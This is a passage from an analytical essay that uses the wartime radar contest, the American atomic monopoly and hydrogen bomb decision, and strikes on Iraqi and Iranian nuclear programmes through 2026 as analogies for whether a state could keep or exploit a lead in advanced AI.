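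The Germans also had no effective counter to the Mosquito, a small and very fast British bomber. Between November 1943 and March 1944, the British lost 10 Mosquitoes in 2,034 flights over Germany, a loss rate of about 0.5%, or a tenth of the main bomber force's. Luttwak's view can explain some of this. According to Hungarian Conservative, he argues that efforts to counter a feared weapon can distract an enemy from a lesser one, which then does serious damage. German defenders had good reason to concentrate on the heavy bombers that were burning their cities. But the Mosquito was also faster than nearly every German night fighter, and changing priorities could not have quickly fixed that.

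Luttwak's claim therefore describes what opponents try to do better than it predicts whether they will succeed. To succeed, they must notice the problem and have the means to answer it before the outcome is settled. According to the Government of Canada, Norman Bottomley, a senior British air officer, warned that jamming could not sustain the night offensive if the German fighter force kept growing. He wanted to bomb the aircraft factories. Jamming left the Germans able to try again, but they could not have done so after losing enough fighters, fuel and factories.

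### When replies would stop working

A technology that improved itself could break this pattern by producing advances faster than a rival could answer them. Suppose the leader introduces an important advance every six months and the rival takes six months to answer each one. The leader then has about one unanswered advance at any time, roughly as in 1943. If AI research cut the interval between advances to two weeks and the rival still took six months to answer each one, the leader would have about a dozen. The rival could keep up only if its own AI sped up its answers.

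For this to happen, the leader would have to speed up production and deployment as well as research. The British understood Window long before they had enough foil of the right length. Attendees at the same official meeting were told that an automatic machine for dropping the foil was still eighteen months away. German engineers had a magnetron to copy in 1943 but could not get a radar based on it into service until the last months of the war.

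The new weapons would also have to be hard for rivals to learn about. The British developed countermeasures using crashed aircraft, careless prisoners and intercepted signals, and a single misdirected crew gave away the SN-2 radar. A leader that used its inventions in battle would risk losing examples to the enemy. It would have the best chance of keeping them secret if it waited to use them until it had enough to win at once. An inferior side might still fail to understand what it had captured, as the German navy failed for months to identify the radar that was finding its submarines.

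A superintelligence's weapons would also have to withstand simple countermeasures. To recover from Window, the Germans needed only pilots with good eyesight and a controller with a radio, not better radar. Metox was much simpler than the radar it detected. It worked because radar has to transmit, and anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up the transmission. A cleverer designer could not remove that limitation from radar, but might find a way to do without radar. A rival facing superintelligence would look for weaknesses like this, which follow from physics however clever the weapon's designer is.

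The leader might need only a temporary advantage. In the spring of 1943, the Allies needed only a few months in which German submarines had no radar warning, together with their other advantages, to win control of the North Atlantic. Naxos, a German radar detector, arrived after the campaign had turned. A short lead in AI could matter in the same way if its holder used it to destroy the rival's ability to respond. The rival's best protection would be forces that could survive until it had a countermeasure.

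## The American monopoly and the hydrogen bomb, 1945 to 1955

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb. This lead lasted four years, while few leads in the radar war lasted even one. The United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb or to secure an agreement that no other country would build one. When the monopoly ended, the United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb, which was far more powerful.

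### A small stockpile

The monopoly was weaker than it looked. The American Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) lists 2 bombs in 1945 and only 13 in 1947. When the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had just taken over the weapons, reported on them to Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, in April 1947, it probably had parts for seven bombs, and none had been assembled. Assembling one took about 39 people more than two days. As late as 1948, the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry an atomic bomb.

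Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a collection of American historical statistics, gives higher numbers. The lower numbers are probably more reliable, because they come from the department that built the bombs. Norris's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) treats the figures the department released in 1993 as official. The Soviet figures below come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table published by CNDP, an Indian disarmament campaign.

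| Year | American bombs (Department of Energy) | American bombs (Gartner) | Soviet bombs (CNDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |

The number of American bombs rose quickly after 1947 because designers had learned to get more from the same material. One change to the bomb's core, tested in the spring of 1948, increased the yield by 75% without any extra uranium or plutonium. Factories began to mass-produce an improved bomb in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test. The Americans therefore had very few bombs until their monopoly was about to end, when the stock became large.

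### The proposals for preventive war

Several prominent people wanted the United States to make, or at least threaten, a preventive attack, which is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a new capability. General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should use the threat of war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design the implosion bomb, favoured attacking soon.

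Some officials kept arguing for war after the Soviet Union tested a bomb. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. The government disowned the speech. A week later, the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, head of its war college, for telling a journalist that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week.

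The military case against an attack was strong. In May 1949 a committee of officers reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff on a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. American planners also knew little about where the Soviet atomic plants were. To be sure of stopping the Soviet programme, the United States would have had to invade and occupy the country, but by 1947 it had cut its forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million.

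Preventive war also faced moral and political objections. NSC-68, a government strategy paper of April 1950, warned that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Truman told the public that September that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators". His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, wondered in a private note in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require the United States to choose the moment for war. But by early 1955 his government's formal policy rejected preventive war.

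The two kinds of objection are hard to separate. In 1946 the United States lacked the bombs and bombers to disarm the Soviet Union, so its refusal to attack is weak evidence of what it would have done with better weapons. By the time it had enough of both, the Soviet Union could retaliate against American allies in Europe. So no American president ever had to decide whether to use an easy and reliable way of keeping the monopoly.

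### What the monopoly gained

James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, expected the bomb to make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with. When he met Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, in London in September 1945, Molotov joked about the bomb and conceded nothing. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe over the next three years. In July 1948, after it blockaded West Berlin, Truman sent bombers to Britain. They were of the type that had destroyed Hiroshima, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union ended the blockade ten months later, but only after Allied aircraft had shown that they could keep the city supplied.

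The strongest case for the monopoly's value is that it let the Americans send most of their soldiers home and still reassure Western Europe. It may also have discouraged Soviet attacks on the aircraft supplying Berlin. But there is no good evidence that Joseph Stalin planned to invade Western Europe, so it is impossible to know whether the bomb prevented one.

### The failure of international control

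In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had tried to prevent a race by proposing to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, so that the Allies could agree on controls as partners. Ord writes that Bohr won over Roosevelt, but that Winston Churchill rejected the idea out of hand. Ord thinks that, in hindsight, the proposal risked little, because Soviet spies were already sending the information home. Roosevelt and Churchill did not know that, and Ord leaves open whether the proposal was wise given what they did know.

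In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. This would have made inspection simpler, because no country could lawfully have such a plant and inspectors would not have had to judge whether one was peaceful.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments that no country could veto, and the United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides on arms control, says the United States aimed to keep its monopoly until international controls had eliminated other countries' programmes.

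Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The American plan was never carried out because the Soviet Union did not consent to it.

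Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to stop its own work and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's required the United States to give up its advantage by destroying those bombs in return for a promise. Each government wanted the other to bear the risk during the transition. The United States also exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, during the talks.

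*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests another reason for the failure. In 1946 the public learned that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, had passed secrets to Moscow, which may have made Western governments less willing to share control. This was probably a minor cause, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme and nothing suggests he would have given it up for a place on an international authority where his opponents had most of the votes.

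### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet leaders learned of the British and American work partly because scientists had stopped publishing on fission. Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the air force, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. Early in 1942 he visited a university library to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and almost nothing on fission from the leading physicists. He concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and wrote to Stalin in April. Ord dates the Soviet discovery that these physicists had stopped publishing to 1940, and does not name Flerov.

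By the time Flerov wrote, Moscow had better evidence. John Cairncross, the private secretary to a British minister, had sent it a summary of the MAUD committee's findings in September 1941, at about the time American scientists were learning of them. In March 1943 Soviet physicists learned from another spy that a reactor would produce plutonium, which could fuel a bomb.

The two most valuable spies were physicists at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazis, arrived with the British team in 1944. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old American, offered to spy for the Soviet Union that same year. Both supplied the design of the implosion bomb. Having two independent accounts reassured the Soviet scientists that the plans were not an American trick. This mattered to them because they had reason to think they would be shot if the first test failed. Altogether, spies passed on about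 10,000 pages of technical material.

Hall told his Soviet contact that the Soviet Union should know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. He still defended his spying on these grounds more than fifty years later, suggesting that an unbroken monopoly might have led the Americans to use the bomb on China. A monopoly can therefore cause leaks if some of the people building the weapon think it unsafe for one country to have it alone. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also blames American security for the leaks. The FBI and army intelligence shared the work and distrusted each other, while Groves worried more about Congress finding out the project's cost than about Soviet spies. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's workers were spies.

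The largest increase in Soviet effort followed the bombing of Hiroshima, which proved that an atomic bomb was possible. Two weeks later, Stalin ordered a crash programme run by a committee under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. Prisoners did much of the construction. In 1950 the CIA estimated that between 330,000 and 460,000 people were working on the programme, compared with 125,000 at the peak of the Manhattan Project.

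Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government also released the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had made its uranium and plutonium. Groves wanted a clear line between what scientists could and could not discuss. The first printing mentioned by mistake that waste products can build up in a reactor and stop it working, and the second left this out. Soviet readers compared the two sentence by sentence, and the omission alerted them to the problem.

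The Americans and British had also tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union. By the end of the war they controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. Separating enough uranium-235 from the Soviet Union's poorer ore would have been slow and expensive. But that ore was good enough to make plutonium in a reactor, and the spies had explained how to use plutonium in a bomb, so the loss of the secrets made controlling the ore less effective. Uranium that the Soviet army captured in Germany brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

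### How much time spying saved

The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians still disagree about how much sooner the copying made it possible:

- Ord reports a common estimate of one to two years.
- Richard Rhodes, whose histories Ord draws on, puts it at two years, mainly because the Soviet scientists learned about plutonium in 1943 instead of from the Americans' own announcements in August 1945.
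- David Holloway, the author of a leading history of the Soviet programme, thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies, which implies a saving of two or three years.
- Michael Gordin, another historian, thinks it may have saved no time at all, because Soviet scientists had to check everything they received. He accepts that it saved them a great deal of uncertainty.

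Checking a working design is usually easier than inventing one, so the stolen plans probably saved the Soviets some time. But Soviet physicists did not depend on them. In 1951 they tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter than their copy of the American bomb and nearly twice as powerful.

Two or three more years of monopoly could have mattered a good deal. The United States had 170 bombs in 1949, when its monopoly ended, and by the Department of Energy's figures it had 438 in 1951 and 841 in 1952. Without the spies, it might have had several times as many bombs by the time its monopoly ended. The number would probably have been lower than those later totals, however, because the build-up after 1949 was partly a response to the Soviet test and the Korean War.

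The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy, describes how British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe that the monopoly was over until they saw other intelligence.

The table lists the first tests by the first five nuclear powers. A weapon counts as a hydrogen bomb here only if it uses an atomic explosion to set off a separate charge of fusion fuel.

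| Country | First atomic bomb | First hydrogen bomb | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 6.2 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 8 November 1957 | 5.1 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 8.5 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 2.7 |

Shulman and Armstrong point out that the Soviet Union had inside knowledge of the Manhattan Project through spies, and Britain had it as a partner. The gaps also depend on when each government decided that it wanted a bomb and could afford one, so they only partly reflect how hard it was to catch up.

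### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to make light atoms fuse, and designers can make it more powerful by adding fuel. Edward Teller had wanted to build one since 1942, but few Americans worked on it while the United States had the only atomic bombs. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, Teller and others demanded a crash programme.

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, about a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. They met at the end of October 1949, and all eight who attended opposed it. They thought there was a better than even chance of success within five years, but nobody yet knew how to make Teller's design work. The effort would also use reactors that could otherwise make plutonium. They argued that atomic bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

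They also had moral objections. Six of the eight wrote that the hydrogen bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" but made their opposition conditional. They wanted Truman to invite other countries to promise not to develop it. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because the weapon would need testing and the United States could probably detect a test.

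The commission opposed the bomb three to two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have such a weapon. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three advisers for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. Fuchs had confessed to British investigators a few days earlier, and news of his arrest soon followed. In March Truman made the project urgent.

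### What each side knew

Truman was right that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb, but he had no firm evidence that it was trying. In fact Soviet physicists had been studying the problem since the mid-1940s. In 1948 one of them, Andrei Sakharov, proposed a bomb made of alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel.

Americans feared that Fuchs had given away the secret of the hydrogen bomb. He had passed on what he knew of Teller's early design, but calculations in 1950 showed that the design would probably not work. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam came up with one that did in early 1951, five years after Fuchs left Los Alamos. They realised that radiation from an atomic bomb could compress fusion fuel in a separate container. Soviet physicists arrived at the same idea in 1954.

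| Test | Yield in megatons | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| American, 1 November 1952 | 10.4 | The new design worked, but the device weighed over 70 tonnes and needed refrigeration |
| Soviet, 12 August 1953 | 0.4 | Sakharov's layers worked in a bomb that an aircraft could carry, though most of the energy came from splitting atoms |
| American, 1 March 1954 | 15 | The new design worked with solid fuel, so aircraft could carry it |
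| Soviet, 22 November 1955 | 1.6 | A Soviet aircraft dropped a bomb based on the same principle as the American ones |

Each side could detect the other's tests but could not always tell what had been tested. American scientists studied the fallout from the 1953 test and concluded that the Soviet bomb did not use the American design. Soviet scientists later said they had learned nothing useful from the fallout of the first American test, although some Western writers suspect they did. If the Soviet account is true, the American lead lasted only three years even though nobody copied the weapon. Better secrecy would not have extended it much, because the Soviet Union had good physicists working on the same problem.

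### Whether restraint could have held

Herbert York, the first director of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued in 1976 that the advisers had been right and the United States could safely have waited. The real programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the first test. If the United States had started only after the Soviet test of August 1953 and worked at the same pace, it would have tested a hydrogen bomb around May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union. By then it would have had well over a thousand atomic bombs, including a type with a yield of half a megaton. It is hard to see how the Soviet Union could have exploited those six months. The Soviet programme might also have moved more slowly without an American one to match.

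Sakharov took the opposite view in his memoirs. He thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way. His opinion carries weight because he worked on the Soviet programme, and because that programme had begun before Truman made his decision.

York and Sakharov may both have been right. A promise would probably not have stopped Soviet research while Stalin lived, but the United States had enough atomic bombs to wait without much danger. Fermi and Rabi's proposal needed only a way to detect violations, and aircraft carrying filters had already detected one Soviet test. In 1952 another panel that Oppenheimer led suggested postponing the first American test to see whether the Soviet Union would agree not to test either, but the government went ahead with the test without finding out.

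The Modern War Institute doubts that AI offers a signal as clear as dust on a filter, and expects neither side to know for certain when a rival's AI has begun to improve itself. A government may risk waiting if it thinks it can detect cheating, but otherwise it has to guess whether its rival is cheating.

Norris argues that rivalry with the Soviet Union was only one cause of the American build-up. The army, navy and air force also competed for nuclear weapons because these were "the things to have", and each asked for large numbers. In the late 1950s an army general told Congress that his service's plans called for 151,000 nuclear weapons. Norris thinks the numbers the services settled on were arbitrary. Competition inside a country can thus keep an arms race going even when the foreign rival is far behind.

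### Castle Bravo

Castle Bravo, tested on 1 March 1954, was the largest nuclear explosion the United States ever set off. Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 5 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers assumed that lithium-7, which made up about 60% of the lithium, would contribute almost nothing. But a fast neutron can break lithium-7 apart, which also produces tritium and frees another neutron. The extra tritium caused more fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

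Radioactive ash from the explosion fell on about 240 people on Rongelap and nearby atolls in the Marshall Islands, and on 28 American servicemen. Children on Rongelap played in the ash. Islanders suffered burns, vomiting and hair loss, and the navy evacuated them about two days later. Many of those exposed as children later developed thyroid tumours. The people of Rongelap returned with American permission in 1957, but left again in 1985 because they feared the island was still contaminated. The ash also fell on 23 Japanese fishermen aboard the *Lucky Dragon*. All became ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

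Rivalry cannot directly explain the error in the yield, since nobody knowingly accepted it. The fallout is better evidence of carelessness. In the hours before the test, forecasters warned that the winds were becoming less favourable, but the commanders went ahead. They had not moved the people of Rongelap beforehand, although the Americans had done so before the much smaller tests of 1946. The government was in a hurry to get a hydrogen bomb that aircraft could carry, especially after the Soviet test in August. But no known record shows that the commanders went ahead that morning because of fear of the Soviet Union, and military organisations have risked other people's safety for weaker reasons.

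### What the lead was worth

The case supports the argument from rivalry. The Soviet Union turned a small project into an enormous one because it feared an American monopoly. The end of that monopoly led Truman to override advisers who thought the hydrogen bomb unnecessary and immoral. The only serious plan for international control also failed because of distrust.

It also supports the opposing argument, because the Soviet Union copied the bomb and ended the monopoly before the United States had enough bombs to dominate anyone. Norris writes that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American advance, including the hydrogen bomb, and that the Americans could never sustain their superiority or take advantage of it. The Soviet Union caught up in technology much faster than in numbers. The Department of Energy counts 841 American bombs in 1952, while CNDP puts the Soviet total at 50.

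The end of the monopoly did not immediately make the world safer. Stalin had earlier refused to support a North Korean invasion of South Korea. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that he agreed in 1950 partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would keep the Americans out. The communist victory in China had also changed his calculations. If he did expect the bomb to keep the Americans out, he was wrong, since they intervened within days. The American stockpile of about 300 bombs had not deterred the invasion either.

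In 1949 the United States led by a single generation of one weapon, and exploiting that lead would have required a world war. Shulman and Armstrong expect an AI monopoly to be easier to keep. They do not expect any one generation of weapons to be decisive against the one before it, but an intelligence explosion could put the leader many generations ahead. They also see a possible benefit in that a state with such an advantage could enforce safety rules on everyone else and let later AI research proceed slowly. This resembles Russell's plan to impose international control by threatening war, except that the threat might be easy to carry out.

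Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that even great superiority lets a state impose its will without doing unacceptable moral harm. He cites the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the people of North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal, who have kept outsiders away with Stone Age technology. But these examples concern governing people or winning them over, and destroying a rival's data centres would be a much smaller task. Nobody has had much reason to conquer North Sentinel either, as Mateusz partly concedes.

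American leaders after 1945 held back from preventive war partly for moral reasons, but also because they expected it to kill millions of people and lead to the loss of Western Europe. If AI let a government disarm a rival without mass deaths or the loss of allied territory, that government would have fewer reasons to hold back than Truman had.

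## Attacks on the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Iran, 1981 to 2026

Truman refused to attack the Soviet nuclear programme, but Israel and the United States have since attacked weaker countries to keep them from getting a bomb. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Around 2009, malicious software called Stuxnet, widely thought to be American and Israeli work, damaged Iranian machines for enriching uranium. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

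An attack on a nuclear programme delays it, because the target has to replace what the attacker destroyed. The attack may also make the target's leaders more determined to have a bomb, so that they give the work more people, money and secrecy. Satellites can photograph the damage within days, but evidence of greater resolve may take decades to emerge.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-designed research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs.

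In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources to work out how the raid affected Iraq's programme. According to USC Dornsife, she drew on interviews with Iraqi nuclear scientists and described the pursuit of a weapon before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized". France had promised to shut down the reactor if it found Iraq misusing it. Iraq wanted Osirak mainly for practice, in case it later got a better reactor that nobody inspected.

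Iraq set up a secret weapons programme three months after the raid. Braut-Hegghammer found that no such programme had existed before. The New Statesman quotes her description of it as well funded, with its own organisation and staff. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* adds that Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to Tuwaitha, the site where Osirak had stood. By 1987 the Iraqis had started work on the bomb itself. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021) reports that the progress Iraq had hidden shocked international inspectors in 1991.

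Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later ran Israeli military intelligence, defends it by saying that the Iraqi programme was "never fully resumed" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*). He has a point about the reactor. The raid and the war with Iran ended Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear companies, and Iraq never replaced Osirak. It had to enrich uranium instead, which Braut-Hegghammer agrees was harder and slower, and it still had no bomb ten years after the raid.

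In August 1981 the US State Department's intelligence branch wrote that the raid had temporarily set back Iraq's nuclear research by limiting its access to materials and technical help. It also warned that the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in eventually getting a weapon.

The trouble with Yadlin's argument is that a raid can delay a bomb only if the target is already working towards one, and in 1981 Iraq hardly was. By 1991, despite what Braut-Hegghammer calls "gross inefficiencies", it was on the threshold of being able to build one. The war that followed Saddam's invasion of Kuwait then stopped the programme, but Israel could not have counted on that in 1981. Scott Silverstone, a political scientist, calls this the "preventive war paradox": an attack succeeds as an operation but leaves the attacker less safe in the long run.

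The raid may not have been the only cause of the secret programme. Iraq had been fighting Iran, a much larger country, since September 1980, and Saddam might have decided to build a bomb anyway. The timing and the Iraqi testimony are good evidence that the raid prompted his decision, but they can't show what he would have done without it.

### How extra effort can cancel a delay

Suppose a country is six years from a bomb, and an attack costs it one year of rebuilding. Its government then doubles the effort, and the work goes twice as fast. The remaining six years of work take three, so the country has a bomb four years after the attack instead of six. In general:

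time to a bomb after an attack = D + W / m

D is the number of years lost, W is how many years the country was from a bomb before the attack, and m is how many times faster it works afterwards. The table sets D to one year.

| Time to a bomb without an attack | After an attack, same speed | After an attack, 1.5 times the speed | After an attack, twice the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 1 year 8 months | 1 year 6 months |
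| 2 years | 3 years | 2 years 4 months | 2 years |
| 3 years | 4 years | 3 years | 2 years 6 months |
| 6 years | 7 years | 5 years | 4 years |

If the work goes twice as fast afterwards, the attack does not delay the bomb for a country that was two years away from one, and any country further away gets it sooner. Doubling the staff and budget usually makes the work less than twice as fast. If the work goes one and a half times as fast, the attack does not delay the bomb for a country that was three years away.

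An attacker could try to regain the lost time by striking again, but it would have to find the new sites, and a government whose plant has been bombed has a strong reason to hide the next one.

### Stuxnet

Iran enriched most of its uranium in centrifuges at Natanz. Between late 2009 and early 2010, it removed about 1,000 of the roughly 8,700 centrifuges installed there. Computer security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, and that November Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges.

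Iran's output still rose. International inspectors' figures imply that Natanz produced about 80 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas a month in the year to November 2009 and about 120 kilograms a month over the following year. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell from about 4,900 in May 2009 to under 3,800 in January 2010, but had recovered to about 4,800 by November 2010.

People who think the attack worked compare this with what Iran might have produced without it. David Albright, a former weapons inspector whose institute linked the missing machines to Stuxnet, argued that Iran had lost centrifuges it could not easily replace, because it was short of the special materials needed to build them. The journalist David Sanger reported internal US government estimates that sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years.

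Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that any setback was small and temporary. She thought the attack might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that it could then fix.

The production figures fit Barzashka's reading better. Iran had thousands of installed centrifuges that were not yet enriching uranium, so it could lose 1,000 and still increase its output. A delay of 18 months is possible only if Iran would otherwise have brought many of those machines into use quickly. Stuxnet may have been part of why they were idle, but this type of centrifuge also broke down often without sabotage.

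There is little sign that Stuxnet hardened Iran's resolve. Iran began enriching some uranium to 20% in February 2010, but it had said this was to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Secret sabotage may provoke a weaker reaction than bombing because the victim may not know at first that it has been attacked, and its leaders need not respond in public.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them, Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, on 22 June. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that the strikes affected an unfinished heavy-water reactor and seven facilities that held nuclear material. The strikes destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and at least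 badly damaged the other two, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025).

President Donald Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Within days, an early American defence intelligence assessment put the setback at "a few months", according to MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025).

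Later American estimates were a little higher. Before the strikes, intelligence agencies thought Iran could make the material for a bomb and build one in three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would need about nine months to a year, according to Middle East Eye's *US intel says war Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear programme* (2026). The delay is the difference between the two estimates, or three to nine months. The "up to a year" that people sometimes quote as the delay is the new total time to build a bomb.

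Ephraim Asculai, who worked at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission for more than forty years, gives a longer estimate in Arutz Sheva's *The threat from Isfahan*. He thinks the damage may delay Iran by at most another two or three years, because Iran still has the people, the knowledge and most of the equipment. The Jewish Chronicle's *Iran ‘building 50 missiles a month’ in push to replenish arsenal* reports that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said in November 2026 that "more than 80 per cent of Iran's nuclear industrial base is gone".

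These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different things. The intelligence agencies estimated how soon Iran could build a single bomb, while Asculai was talking about the programme as a whole and Hegseth about factories. A country can lose most of its nuclear industry and still make a few bombs from uranium it has already enriched.

### The missing uranium

On the day the bombing began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% uranium-235, of which its inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. A bomb normally uses uranium at about 90%, but most of the work of reaching that level is done by 60%. Natural uranium contains about 8,400 kilograms of uranium-238 for every 60 kilograms of uranium-235. At 60% enrichment, only 40 kilograms of that uranium-238 are left, and at 90%, less than 7. By the agency's usual measure, about 42 kilograms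 of uranium at 60% would be enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so Iran had enough for about ten.

Nobody outside Iran has been able to check on this uranium since. Before the strikes, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Iran has since kept them out of every bombed site. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, reported that his agency could not conclude "that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material", though he had no proof that Iran was building a bomb.

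Much of the uranium is probably still in tunnels at Isfahan. In June 2026 Grossi said the "widespread impression" was that it had not moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). But satellite photographs from early that year showed vehicles regularly coming and going near the tunnel entrance.

Iran may also have an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) explains that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that morning and they never went. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained any uranium.

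The strikes therefore deprived Iran of most of its known capacity to enrich uranium, but they also left other governments knowing much less about the programme. Their knowledge was already incomplete. Iran had barred inspectors from its centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so they did not know in 2025 how many spare centrifuges it had.

### The fighting of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump has said the war is meant to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, but the attacks did little further damage to its nuclear programme. The IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab. Something also hit a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station.

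After two months of war, American intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. The Express Tribune's *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) explains that the attacks had focused on conventional military targets. When the IAEA's board met in November 2026, there had still been no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025, according to The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026).

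Negotiators came close to dealing with the enriched uranium. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian summary of Grossi's November report, describes a memorandum that Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June 2026. They agreed that a final deal would settle what happened to the uranium, and that Iran could dilute it on site under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later Trump declared the memorandum over. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

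The evidence is mixed on whether the attacks have hardened Iran's resolve. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law eight days after the June 2025 strikes ended, and some Iranians want to leave the treaty that forbids their country to build nuclear weapons, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026) reports. Khamenei had publicly said that Islam forbids nuclear weapons. If he meant it, the attackers killed a leader who was holding the programme back. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reports new alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, a site that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

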